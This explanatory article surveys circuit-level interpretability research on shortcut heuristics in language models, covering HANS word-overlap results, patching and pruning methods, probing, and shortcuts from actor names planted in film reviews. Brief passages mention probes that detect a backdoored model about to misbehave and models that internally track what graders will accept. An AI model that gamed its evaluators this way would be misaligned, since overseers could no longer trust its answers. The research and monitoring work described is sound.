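# Circuit-level analyses of heuristic shortcuts inside language models

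## Shortcuts, circuits and how a circuit is found

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second, the hypothesis. For the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", the correct label is *entailment*. A language model can reach this label by working out who paid whom, or just by matching words, since every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) contrasts this premise with "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words but does not imply the hypothesis. A model that only matches words still answers *entailment*.

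For the first pair, the label alone does not show which route the model took. Circuit-level analysis tries to identify the route by finding the components inside the model that produced the label and the part of the input they responded to.

### What counts as a shortcut

A heuristic shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are in the other two. At least three rules sort these pictures correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three also work on new pictures from the same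 source. The network learned to sort by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when stars and moons appeared in each other's corners.

A high score on ordinary test data cannot reveal whether a model relies on a shortcut. Test sets usually come from a random split of the same collection as the training set, so the shortcut's cue is equally reliable in both. Only data in which the cue does not predict the right answer can show whether the model uses the shortcut or the intended rule.

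Language datasets can also reward shortcuts. One is the word-overlap rule, which treats a premise as entailing any hypothesis built from its words. In MNLI, a standard training set for inference, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a model could keep the rule and handle them with an extra cue about negation. The researchers then built HANS, a test set in which half the sentence pairs break the rule. Four models trained on MNLI, including the then state-of-the-art BERT, scored well on MNLI's own test data. On HANS, they were nearly always right where the rule gives the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% where it does not, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs whose hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

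That result concerns the behaviour of models from 2019. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the errors are consistent with the heuristic. Two models can make the same errors through different computations, and a list of errors does not show where in either model the computation happens.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each token position passes through a stack of layers. Every component in a layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. This running sum is called the residual stream.

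Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at the positions it can attend to, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the "value" vectors at those positions. It then adds the result to the residual stream at the query's position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at one position without using information from other positions. In the word-overlap shortcut, for example, only an attention head can connect "actor" in the hypothesis with "actor" in the premise.

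Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream out as a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step known as layer normalisation,

final vector = token embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers.

The model then multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Circuit researchers mostly work with the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer token minus the logit of another. A logit difference of *d* makes the first answer e^*d* times as probable as the second.

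The best-known example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

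Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for a particular behaviour. The circuit they found contains 26 attention heads.

### Tracing an answer back to components

The cheapest method is direct logit attribution. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can take one component's output *z* and compute its own share of the logit difference between answers A and B:

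LD(*z*) = *z* · (*W*[A] − *W*[B]),

where *W*[A] and *W*[B] are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two answers. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, use this formula to see which heads push a film review towards "positive" or "negative". A relative of the method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer and shows which answer leads at that depth. Neither method changes anything in the model, and direct attribution misses components that act through others. In GPT-2 small, certain heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. They barely write to the logits at all. Other heads read their signal and steer the final heads' attention away from "John".

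Researchers have to interfere with a component to find out what depends on it. Ablation does this by removing the component's contribution. Wang and colleagues found that setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a fixed offset. They instead replaced the output with its mean over a set of reference sentences. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies across those sentences, so the choice of sentences matters. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences, which all repeat a name, would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

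Activation patching is more selective. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and records the logit difference, then runs it on the altered ("corrupted") prompt and stores the internal activations. In a third run, the researcher uses the clean prompt again but replaces one activation with its stored counterpart. If the logit difference drops, the component that produced that activation carried information that distinguishes the prompts.

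What patching finds depends on how the two prompts differ. With the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" held fixed, changing the premise from "The judge was paid by the actor" to "The actor was paid by the judge" reverses the roles but keeps the shared words, so patching picks out components that respond to roles. Changing the premise from "The actor was paid by the judge" to "The lawyer was paid by the doctor" removes the shared nouns, but the hypothesis follows from neither premise, so patching picks out components that respond to overlap. Going straight from "The judge was paid by the actor" to "The lawyer was paid by the doctor" would mix the two effects, and a head found that way might belong to the shortcut or to real inference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the general point that a positive result applies only to the difference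 between the two prompts.

The result also depends on the direction of patching. Pasting corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") shows whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Pasting clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") shows whether it is sufficient to restore it. These tests can disagree. Suppose component C fires only if both A and B do. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone restores nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A alone restores the behaviour, but noising A alone doesn't break it because B still activates C. Wang and colleagues found an example of the second arrangement in GPT-2 small, where "backup" heads copy the right name into the output only once the usual heads are removed.

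The metric used to score a patch also affects the findings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL during factual recall and found that the last token of the subject looked considerably more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to it roughly linearly. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

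Ordinary patching lets a change spread to everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts it to chosen routes. They first patched only the direct route from each head to the logits and found the heads that write the name. They then patched only the routes into those heads' queries and found the heads that control which positions they attend to. Repeating this step traces the circuit backwards from output to input. Testing every route is slow, but there are automated versions. One family, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the connections at once, but the approximation can miss interactions.

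Structured pruning starts with the whole model and tests how much of it can be removed. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, give every attention head and MLP layer a switch, set to 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it, and mean-ablate whatever they drop. During the search, the switches take values between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust them. The search minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far the pruned model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's, while a penalty on the number of components kept pushes towards a target size. At the end, a threshold sets each switch to 0 or 1. The model's weights stay frozen so that the search can't train a new solution. Pruning finds a set of components that is enough to produce the behaviour on the data used, but it doesn't show what each component does. Different random starts can give different sets.

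### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model compares the labels *entailment* and *non-entailment*. Three heads, A, B and C, write directly to the output, and the rest of the model is a fourth item. The corrupted prompt lacks the shared words.

| Component | Contribution, clean prompt | Contribution, corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Head B | +1.5 | +0.2 |
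| Head C | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Everything else | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| **Logit difference** | **4.0** | **0.0** |

Pasting head A's corrupted output into the clean run cuts the head's contribution from 2.5 to 0.3, so the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.8, a decrease of 55%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses this kind of figure in preference to a count of flipped answers. The answer does not flip in this example, because 1.8 still favours *entailment*, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that head A does nothing.

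Next, propose that heads A and B are the circuit. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that they reproduce alone. Keep A and B at their clean values and set the rest to their corrupted ones, which gives 2.5 + 1.5 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 3.5. Then

faithfulness = (3.5 − 0.0) / (4.0 − 0.0) = 87.5%.

Adding head C, which also responds to the prompt, brings the total to 3.1 and lowers the faithfulness to 77.5%. C pushes against the answer, so leaving it out makes the circuit look more faithful than it is. Wang and colleagues found such negative heads in GPT-2 small, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that how to score circuits containing these heads is still an unsolved problem.

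The arithmetic assumes that the other heads do not change when A changes. If B were a backup that compensated for 70% of the loss of A, the drop would shrink from 2.2 to 0.66. Heimersheim and Nanda report that rate from work on self-repair in language models.

Papers measure faithfulness differently, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Wang and colleagues test whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and whether it has missing or superfluous components. Bhaskar and colleagues call a subnetwork faithful on a dataset if its accuracy is within 3% of the full model's. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 on reviews in which an actor's name predicted the label. Replacing a random name with that of an actor tied to bad reviews cut accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. Pasting only the circuit's activations from those runs into the random-name runs cut it by 11.0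 points, which they report as 57% of the effect. Barez and colleagues say circuits usually account for only 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

### Information present and information used

A linear probe reveals less about a model than a circuit does. The researcher collects activations from one layer, labels each with a property such as "these sentences share their nouns", and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore the property, or the probe may have relied on something correlated with it. One check is to retrain the probe on random labels and see how accurate it still is.

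BERT probably had information about subject and object that its answers did not depend on. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same version of BERT did well in earlier work on matching verbs to their subjects, which takes some ability to tell subject from object. After training on MNLI, it still scored 0% when the subject and object traded places.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. If performance falls, the model was probably relying on the removed information, though the removal can take other information with it. If performance doesn't change, the model may have used a redundant copy instead. Steering adds a direction to the activations, often the difference between the average activations for two contrasting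 sets of prompts. A consistent shift in behaviour is evidence that the direction has causal influence. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches its answer, because the added vector can disturb several features at once or activate a pathway that ordinary inputs don't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes an "interpretability illusion" of this kind for patches to a few chosen directions.

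For many purposes, it is enough to know that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that detect, with an AUROC above 99% (100% would be perfect separation), when a model with a deliberately planted backdoor is about to misbehave. A monitor can use such probes without anyone knowing the mechanism. Explaining *why* a model gave an answer requires more evidence, especially when the suspected reason is not a cue in the text. A model might also choose an answer by evaluator modelling, which means it internally represents what a test suite, a reward model or a human grader will accept, separately from whether the answer is right. Both cues and evaluator modelling can lead to a correct answer for the wrong reason, and the two can look the same from outside. It is still an open question whether they leave different internal traces, and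 researchers have so far approached it with different methods in different models.

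## Word overlap in natural language inference

The word-overlap rule, which ignores word order, is the broadest of three heuristics that McCoy and colleagues built HANS to detect. The subsequence heuristic applies only when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. The constituent heuristic also requires that stretch to be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause, so any premise-hypothesis pair that fits it also fits the other two.

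MNLI gives a model little reason to doubt the narrower rules. Its training set contains 1,274 examples that support the subsequence heuristic and 72 that contradict it. For the constituent heuristic, the counts are 1,004 and 58. MNLI has three labels (*entailment*, *contradiction* and *neutral*), and HANS merges the last two into *non-entailment*. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test data and did as follows on HANS:

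| Heuristic | A pair on which it fails | BERT, where the heuristic is right | BERT, where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

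HANS consists of sentence pairs generated from templates, with 1,000 pairs per template. Each heuristic has five templates that support it and five that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which the nouns make plausible subjects for the verbs, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. They also kept the three heuristics' sets from overlapping. For example, no hypothesis in the lexical-overlap set is an unbroken stretch of its premise.

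BERT's few successes came mostly from certain sentence types. It got about half of the pairs right when the hypothesis was a clause introduced by "if" or "unless", as in the table's last row, but none when the hypothesis was the other clause of an "unless" sentence. So BERT didn't apply one rule to every pair with shared words, and it seems to have learned some exceptions.

BERT's architecture allows it to do well on HANS. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT scored 100% on all three heuristics. But when they left out passive premises that entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on premises of that kind. The added examples still included many passive premises that do not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to label every passive premise as non-entailing.

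### Different subnetworks in one model

Bhaskar and colleagues looked inside a BERT model that had partly overcome these heuristics. They fine-tuned the 12-layer version on all of MNLI for five passes and tested it on HANS pairs for which the heuristics give the wrong answer. It scored 86.7% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". McCoy and colleagues' BERT had scored 0% on these.

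Training time probably explains part of the difference. In Bhaskar and colleagues' training run, MNLI accuracy levelled off early, and HANS accuracy began to rise much later. Chance also matters, since they cite earlier work in which BERT models that differed only in their random seeds scored similarly on MNLI but very differently on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scores 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the lexical-overlap pairs that break the rule, with a spread of 9.8 points around the second figure.

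The analysis concentrates on the four HANS subcases where the model generalised best. Two test the lexical-overlap heuristic, with subject-object swaps and sentences containing a prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager"). The other two test the constituent heuristic, with the hypothesis embedded under "if" or under a verb such as "said". On most of the remaining subcases, the model never improved, so the results do not describe generalisation across HANS as a whole.

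Bhaskar and colleagues then pruned this model 12 times at 50% sparsity, removing half of its components (attention heads and MLP layers), and 12 times at 70%. The runs at each sparsity differed only in their random seed. Pruning could have removed MLP layers but never did, so the subnetworks differ only in their attention heads.

At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI. On the "if" subcase, they ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, while the full model scored 33.0%. They also differed in *what* they got right:

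| | Subject-object swap | Embedded under "if" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

These two subnetworks match the model equally well on MNLI scores, but one has lost most of the model's ability to detect swaps, and the other has lost much of its ability to handle the word "if".

At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI, against 83.3% for the full model, but they failed almost completely on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the wrong answer. They did slightly better than the full model on the pairs where the heuristics give the right answer. At intermediate sparsities, accuracy on HANS fell fairly smoothly as the researchers removed more components. They found no subnetwork with less than 70% of the components that generalised as well as the full model.

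This variation also matters for methods that look for a single circuit behind a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that standard methods average their scores over a whole dataset and return one circuit, without testing whether the same mechanism handles every example. In BERT, pruning affects swaps and "if" clauses differently, so a circuit averaged over both could be a mixture that handles neither.

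### Competition or a shared core

One explanation for such varied subnetworks is that the model contains several competing solutions. This idea comes from research on grokking, in which a small network trained on an artificial task such as arithmetic memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to generalise to new ones. On this account, a memorising subnetwork and a general one coexist, and the model generalises when the general one becomes dominant. BERT's late improvement on HANS looks similar enough to make this a reasonable guess.

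Bhaskar and colleagues propose a different account, the heuristic core. The model first learns a small set of heads that compute shallow features, such as which words occur in both sentences. It generalises later by adding heads that compute something more complex from those features, while the shallow heads remain in use.

To separate the accounts, the researchers measured the model's effective size on a chosen dataset, which is the size of the smallest subnetwork that is faithful there, by their standard of accuracy within 3 points of the full model's. They pruned saved copies of the model from successive stages of training, in steps of 5% sparsity, and averaged over three seeds. The two accounts predict different results:

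| | Competing subnetworks | Heuristic core | Result in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads shared by generalising and non-generalising subnetworks | Few or none | A common set | Nine heads in all 24 subnetworks |
| Effective size on HANS as the model starts to generalise | Falls, as a compact general solution replaces a bulky one | Rises, as the model adds heads | Rises steeply |
| Heads in use just before generalisation | Largely replaced | Kept | The same nine heads present |

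Nine shared heads are far more than chance would produce. If each of BERT's 144 heads had an independent 30% chance of surviving in a 70%-sparsity subnetwork, the expected number to survive in 12 such subnetworks would be 144 × 0.3^12, or about 0.00008. The pattern extends beyond the nine, since heads that often survived at 50% sparsity also tended to survive at 70% (a rank correlation of 0.82).

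Overlap above chance is to be expected, though, because every pruning run was meant to reproduce the same model's predictions, so any head that matters for ordinary MNLI examples should turn up repeatedly. The overlap is still evidence against the competing-subnetworks account, in which a general solution and a shallow one use separate parts of the model, but it doesn't show what the shared heads do.

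The rise in effective size also needs careful interpretation. Early in training, the model labels nearly every HANS pair *entailment*. A tiny subnetwork that always answers *entailment* would count as matching it, so effective size on those pairs is almost bound to start low. The researchers partly guarded against this by repeating the measurement on an equal mix of MNLI and HANS, where a constant answer would fail. Effective size rose there too, but stayed roughly flat on MNLI alone, so the additional components were helping with the harder cases. The competing-subnetworks account is also hard to reconcile with the finished model, in which no compact subnetwork generalises as well as the whole.

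*Reason to Rote* (2025) also found shared components, in models that had memorised wrong labels in reasoning tasks. It used edge attribution patching and found that the circuit for general answers was often a subset of the circuit for memorised ones. These models developed part of the general mechanism first and built memorisation on top of it, whereas BERT learned the shallow features first. In both cases, listing the components would be a poor way to tell the two mechanisms apart.

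### What the core heads attend to

Four of the nine heads attend mainly between words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis. When "doctor" and "president" swap places, these heads still connect each word to its repetition. They respond to a relation between two positions, unlike a head that determines the label from one telltale word. Some of the other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next word. The heads in the higher layers are harder to characterise but often attend to the special token that separates the sentences, possibly collecting information from the whole input.

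An attention pattern shows where a head reads from, but not whether the model's answer depends on that head. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this for four heads in GPT-2 that appear to link verbs to their subjects. Redirecting the attention of all four to a distracting noun weakened the model's preference for continuations that fit the true subject, but did not reverse it, so other components must also have carried information about the subject. The word-matching heads in BERT need the same kind of causal test.

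### Removing the core heads

Bhaskar and colleagues removed each of the nine heads from the full model in turn. They also removed three of them together. These are the most informative results, with accuracy in per cent:

| Removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Under "if" | Under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
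| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| The heads from layers 2, 3 and 4 above, together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Deleting these heads made the model less robust, whereas deleting heads that only implemented a shortcut should have made it more robust. Removing layer 4 head 0 cut accuracy on swaps by 41.3 points and hardly changed accuracy on MNLI. Removing all three early heads left the model at 80.4% on MNLI but almost eliminated its ability to detect swaps. Removing a head from outside the core changed accuracy by half a point on average.

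This is likely because the better solution uses the same word matches as the shortcut but also compares the words' grammatical roles. Suppose the premise is "The doctor advised the president" and the hypothesis is "The president advised the doctor". To reject the hypothesis, a model needs to connect the two mentions of "doctor" and detect that one is a subject and the other an object. A word-matching head can provide the connection, which a later head needs to compare the roles.

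The exact steps in that example are an interpretation. The ablations show that correct answers depend on the early heads, but Bhaskar and colleagues did not trace the connections from those heads to later ones. They say they weren't looking for circuits that can be interpreted piece by piece. Path patching from the early heads into the later heads' inputs would test the proposed route more directly.

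The removals also raise a question about whether these heads should be called "heuristic". Every pair in the swap subcase is a non-entailment, so a score of 3.6% means that the damaged model answered *entailment* 96.4% of the time. A word-overlap shortcut would behave this way, but three of the supposed heuristic heads had been removed, so the shortcut's answer must have reached the output by another route. Perhaps other heads also detect shared words, or perhaps the model defaults to *entailment* when it detects no mismatch. The evidence for calling these heads heuristic comes mostly from their attention patterns and their presence in subnetworks that fail HANS. The ablations are better evidence that the early heads contribute to correct answers.

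Not all nine heads play this role. Removing layer 8 head 11 raised accuracy on all four subcases but lowered MNLI accuracy by 2.3 points. Removing layer 10 head 10 raised accuracy by 8.1 points on the "if" subcase and 5.3 on the verb subcase, but slightly lowered it on the other two. These late heads behave more like removable shortcut components, but the gains are small and neither removal fixes the model.

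Bhaskar and colleagues describe the combined effect of the three early heads as superadditive, meaning that the joint loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses. This is true for swaps, where the individual losses add up to 75.8 points and the joint loss is 83.1, and by a smaller margin for prepositional phrases (59.9 against 62.4). In the "if" subcase, however, the individual losses add up to 21.1 points and the joint loss is only 12.9. The superadditive effect therefore seems to be limited to the lexical-overlap cases rather than extending to everything the model learned beyond its shortcuts.

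### Paraphrases, RoBERTa and GPT-2

The researchers repeated the analysis on QQP, a dataset of question pairs from the website Quora. The task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and a model could again rely on word overlap. An adversarial test set, PAWS-QQP, contains pairs such as "How are noble gases stable?" and "How are stable gases noble?", which share every word but differ in meaning.

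Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork of the QQP model, and five of them were also in the MNLI core. Layer 4 head 0 and layer 2 head 5 again had the strongest effects. Accuracy on the adversarial pairs fell from 14.8% to 3.3% when the first was removed and to 9.9% when the second was removed, while accuracy on QQP changed by no more than a point in either case. This result is weaker than the one for MNLI because the QQP model had little generalisation to lose. The shared heads are still informative, because both models started from the same pretrained BERT and the word-matching heads may have existed before either round of fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues raise that possibility but did not test it.

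RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but a different pretraining procedure, showed similar but milder effects. The full model scored 99.4% on swaps, and its subnetworks at 50% sparsity ranged from 46.0% to 87.0%, though all scored 84–86% on MNLI. Eleven heads appeared in every subnetwork and were already in use before the model generalised. Removing the most important one, layer 6 head 11, cut accuracy on prepositional phrases from 93.2% to 73.9% and on swaps to 89.8%. No single head mattered as much as BERT's layer 4 head 0. Effective size rose with generalisation, as in BERT.

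The results for GPT-2 small fit less well. The model generalised so poorly that its accuracy exceeded 30% on only one adversarial subcase, "if". Pruned versions again had similar MNLI scores and different HANS scores. But as the researchers pruned more, average accuracy on "if" rose, from 26.9% at 40% sparsity to 33.9% at 60%, while accuracy on pairs that follow the heuristics fell. Heavier pruning had instead pushed BERT towards the heuristics.

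GPT-2's shared heads also had opposite effects on accuracy. Removing layer 5 head 5 raised accuracy on "if" from 47.4% to 57.6%, and removing layer 1 head 0 lowered it to 34.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned shortcuts for spotting contradictions as well as entailment, which would explain why pruning doesn't simply return it to answering *entailment*. This is still a guess, and they leave several of the GPT-2 results unexplained. The evidence for a shared core is good in two closely related models and partial in a third.

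### When the heuristics appear

The pruning results leave open how much of the shortcut comes from pretraining. To investigate this, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, fine-tuned the larger, 24-layer version of BERT on MNLI samples of different sizes, using only the *entailment* and *contradiction* examples. They then turned MNLI and HANS examples into statements with a "yes" or "no" answer attached and trained a linear probe to tell the true statements from the false ones.

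These are the probe's accuracies at layer 23, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned models:

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Probe on MNLI | Probe on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% |
| 25 | 59% | 67% |
| 100 | 58% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 70% |
| 8,000 | 73% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 86% | 72% |
| 8,000 from MNLI and 8,000 from HANS | 83% | 83% |

With up to 1,000 MNLI examples, the probe did about as well on HANS as on MNLI, or better. With 8,000 or more, it did clearly worse on HANS. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux interpret this gap as the heuristics appearing. The gap was largest in the last five of the 24 layers. The model fine-tuned on both datasets had no gap, so the probe can do well on HANS when the training data discourages the shortcut.

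The correct answer is harder to read from the activations for HANS than for MNLI, but this gap doesn't identify the cue that the model used instead. Accuracy on HANS also dropped sharply with 8,000 examples and then recovered with 16,000. The researchers could not fully explain this pattern, which was weaker at layer 24. They also did not separate the three heuristics. The approximate timing is more reliable than the size of the gap at any one point.

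After fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, the model's answers on HANS were still at chance, but the labelled probe could recover the right answer 72% of the time. The model therefore contained some of the needed information but did not use it. However, a second probe, contrast-consistent search, stayed close to chance on HANS in every model fine-tuned only on MNLI. This method uses no labels and looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. The labelled probe may have combined scattered traces of information rather than detected a ready-made representation of entailment.

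These findings are compatible with the idea that pretraining produces heads that match repeated words, and fine-tuning then teaches BERT to treat a match as a sign of entailment. The study also seems to cover an earlier stage of learning than the pruning work, because its largest MNLI sample is about 4% of the full training set, which Bhaskar and colleagues went through five times. The two studies suggest that the shortcut appears within the first several thousand examples and that the partial correction takes far longer. However, no one has followed a single model through both stages with both methods, and the two studies used BERT models of different sizes.

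### Larger and newer models

Every circuit-level result above comes from models released in 2018 and 2019, with at most a few hundred million parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more might generalise differently. As of October 2026, no published study appears to trace the word-overlap heuristic through the circuits of a model that large.

Behavioural tests suggest that the heuristic has at least become weaker. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tested GPT-4 without worked examples in the prompt, using pairs designed around the same three heuristics. Where the correct label was *non-entailment*, GPT-4 scored 100% on lexical overlap, 73.5% on subsequences and 80% on constituents. It scored about 96% on the matching *entailment* pairs for all three. GPT-4 evidently did not treat shared words alone as proof of entailment, but the lower scores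 on the other two sets could reflect either a remaining bias towards phrases copied whole from the premise or sentences that are harder to parse.

Newer models can still get many inference questions right from incomplete sentences. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted the nouns from the test items and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance remained. On MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72%, GPT-4o kept 56% (after a correction for its tendency to favour one answer) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. Without nouns, a sentence often doesn't specify who did what to whom, so some of these answers must come from other cues. The experiment doesn't show that word overlap is one of them, and it didn't examine the models' internals.

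*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing components in a newer model. The researchers found attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that help to process filler-gap dependencies, in which a phrase appears away from the place where the reader interprets it, as "what" does in "What did the actor buy?". They then scaled the heads' activations while the model answered HANS questions. Accuracy was 52.3% with the activations unchanged, 51.6% with a multiplier of 0.8, and 54.9% with a multiplier of 1.5.

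That effect is in the direction one would expect if heads that track sentence structure help a model avoid relying on word overlap. However, it is small, and the model's accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would give. The reported scores also combine pairs that follow the heuristics with pairs that break them, so the 2.6-point change could come from either better use of syntax or a shift in how often the model answers *entailment*.

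*Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (2026) examines the mechanism of inference more directly. It uses premise-hypothesis pairs that differ by a single change in meaning to test whether a model represents the kind of change or only the resulting label. In four open-weight models, the kind of change could be decoded from the activations with 84.8–99% accuracy, and the researchers used steering to test whether the corresponding directions affect the answer. The same design could be applied to word overlap by keeping the shared words fixed while changing their roles, the contrast that revealed BERT's dependence on its early heads.

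## Single words and plausible conclusions as cues

A model has to compare two sentences to use the word-overlap shortcut, but other cues require no comparison. An actor's name can predict whether a film review is positive, and a word such as "not" can predict that a hypothesis contradicts its premise. The plausibility of a conclusion can also be a cue, one that depends on what the model has learned about the world.

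### Planted names in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues studied single-word cues by planting actors' names in film reviews. Their dataset, ActorCorr, consists of IMDB reviews cut to two sentences each. They used software to find the actors' names and replaced them with names they chose, matched for gender. In the training data, one actor appeared only in positive reviews (the "Good" actor) and another only in negative ones (the "Bad" actor). They chose both actors arbitrarily.

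The classifier was GPT-2, which the researchers fine-tuned on 24,862 reviews. Its prompt contains the review and two options, "A: negative" and "B: positive", and its answer is the letter with the higher logit. They tested it on about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions. These are the accuracies, averaged over four models trained with different actors:

| | Original actor | Good actor | Bad actor |
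|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 84.09% | 96.78% | 54.30% |
| Negative reviews | 69.91% | 33.43% | 87.41% |

The name helps when it agrees with the review and does a lot of damage when it doesn't. Eshuijs and colleagues summarise the damage as the anti-correlated accuracy change (ACAC), which is the average loss of accuracy when the misleading name replaces the original one:

ACAC = ½ × [(84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)] = 33.14 points.

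The models learned this shortcut from very few examples. The paper gives the planted name's frequency as both 0.3% and 0.03% of the training set, but its count of 72 reviews out of 24,862 matches 0.3%. At a frequency of 1%, the models misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. At 0.1%, or about 24 reviews, the Good actor's name cut accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points in two of the four models and by less than one point in the other two. At the same frequency, a name that matched its label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

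### From the name to the label

To trace the shortcut, the researchers used path patching on 200 positive reviews. They compared runs containing the Bad actor's name with runs containing a random name of the same gender and token count.

Eshuijs and colleagues first patched the direct routes from each component to the output. The largest effect came from layer 11 head 2, in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers (numbered from 0). Heads 10 and 6 in layer 10 had smaller effects. They call these heads "label heads" because their output directly favours one label. Layer 11 head 2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and pushed harder towards a label when that name was present. No MLP layer had much direct effect.

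The MLP layers mattered one step earlier. When the researchers patched only the routes into the label heads' values, the first MLP layer stood out and several later ones had smaller effects. Patching the routes into the heads' keys gave nearly the same result. The proposed mechanism therefore has two steps:

1. The first MLP layer adds information specific to the actor to the vector at the name's position.
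2. The label heads read that information and write a push towards one label at the final position, where the model gives its answer.

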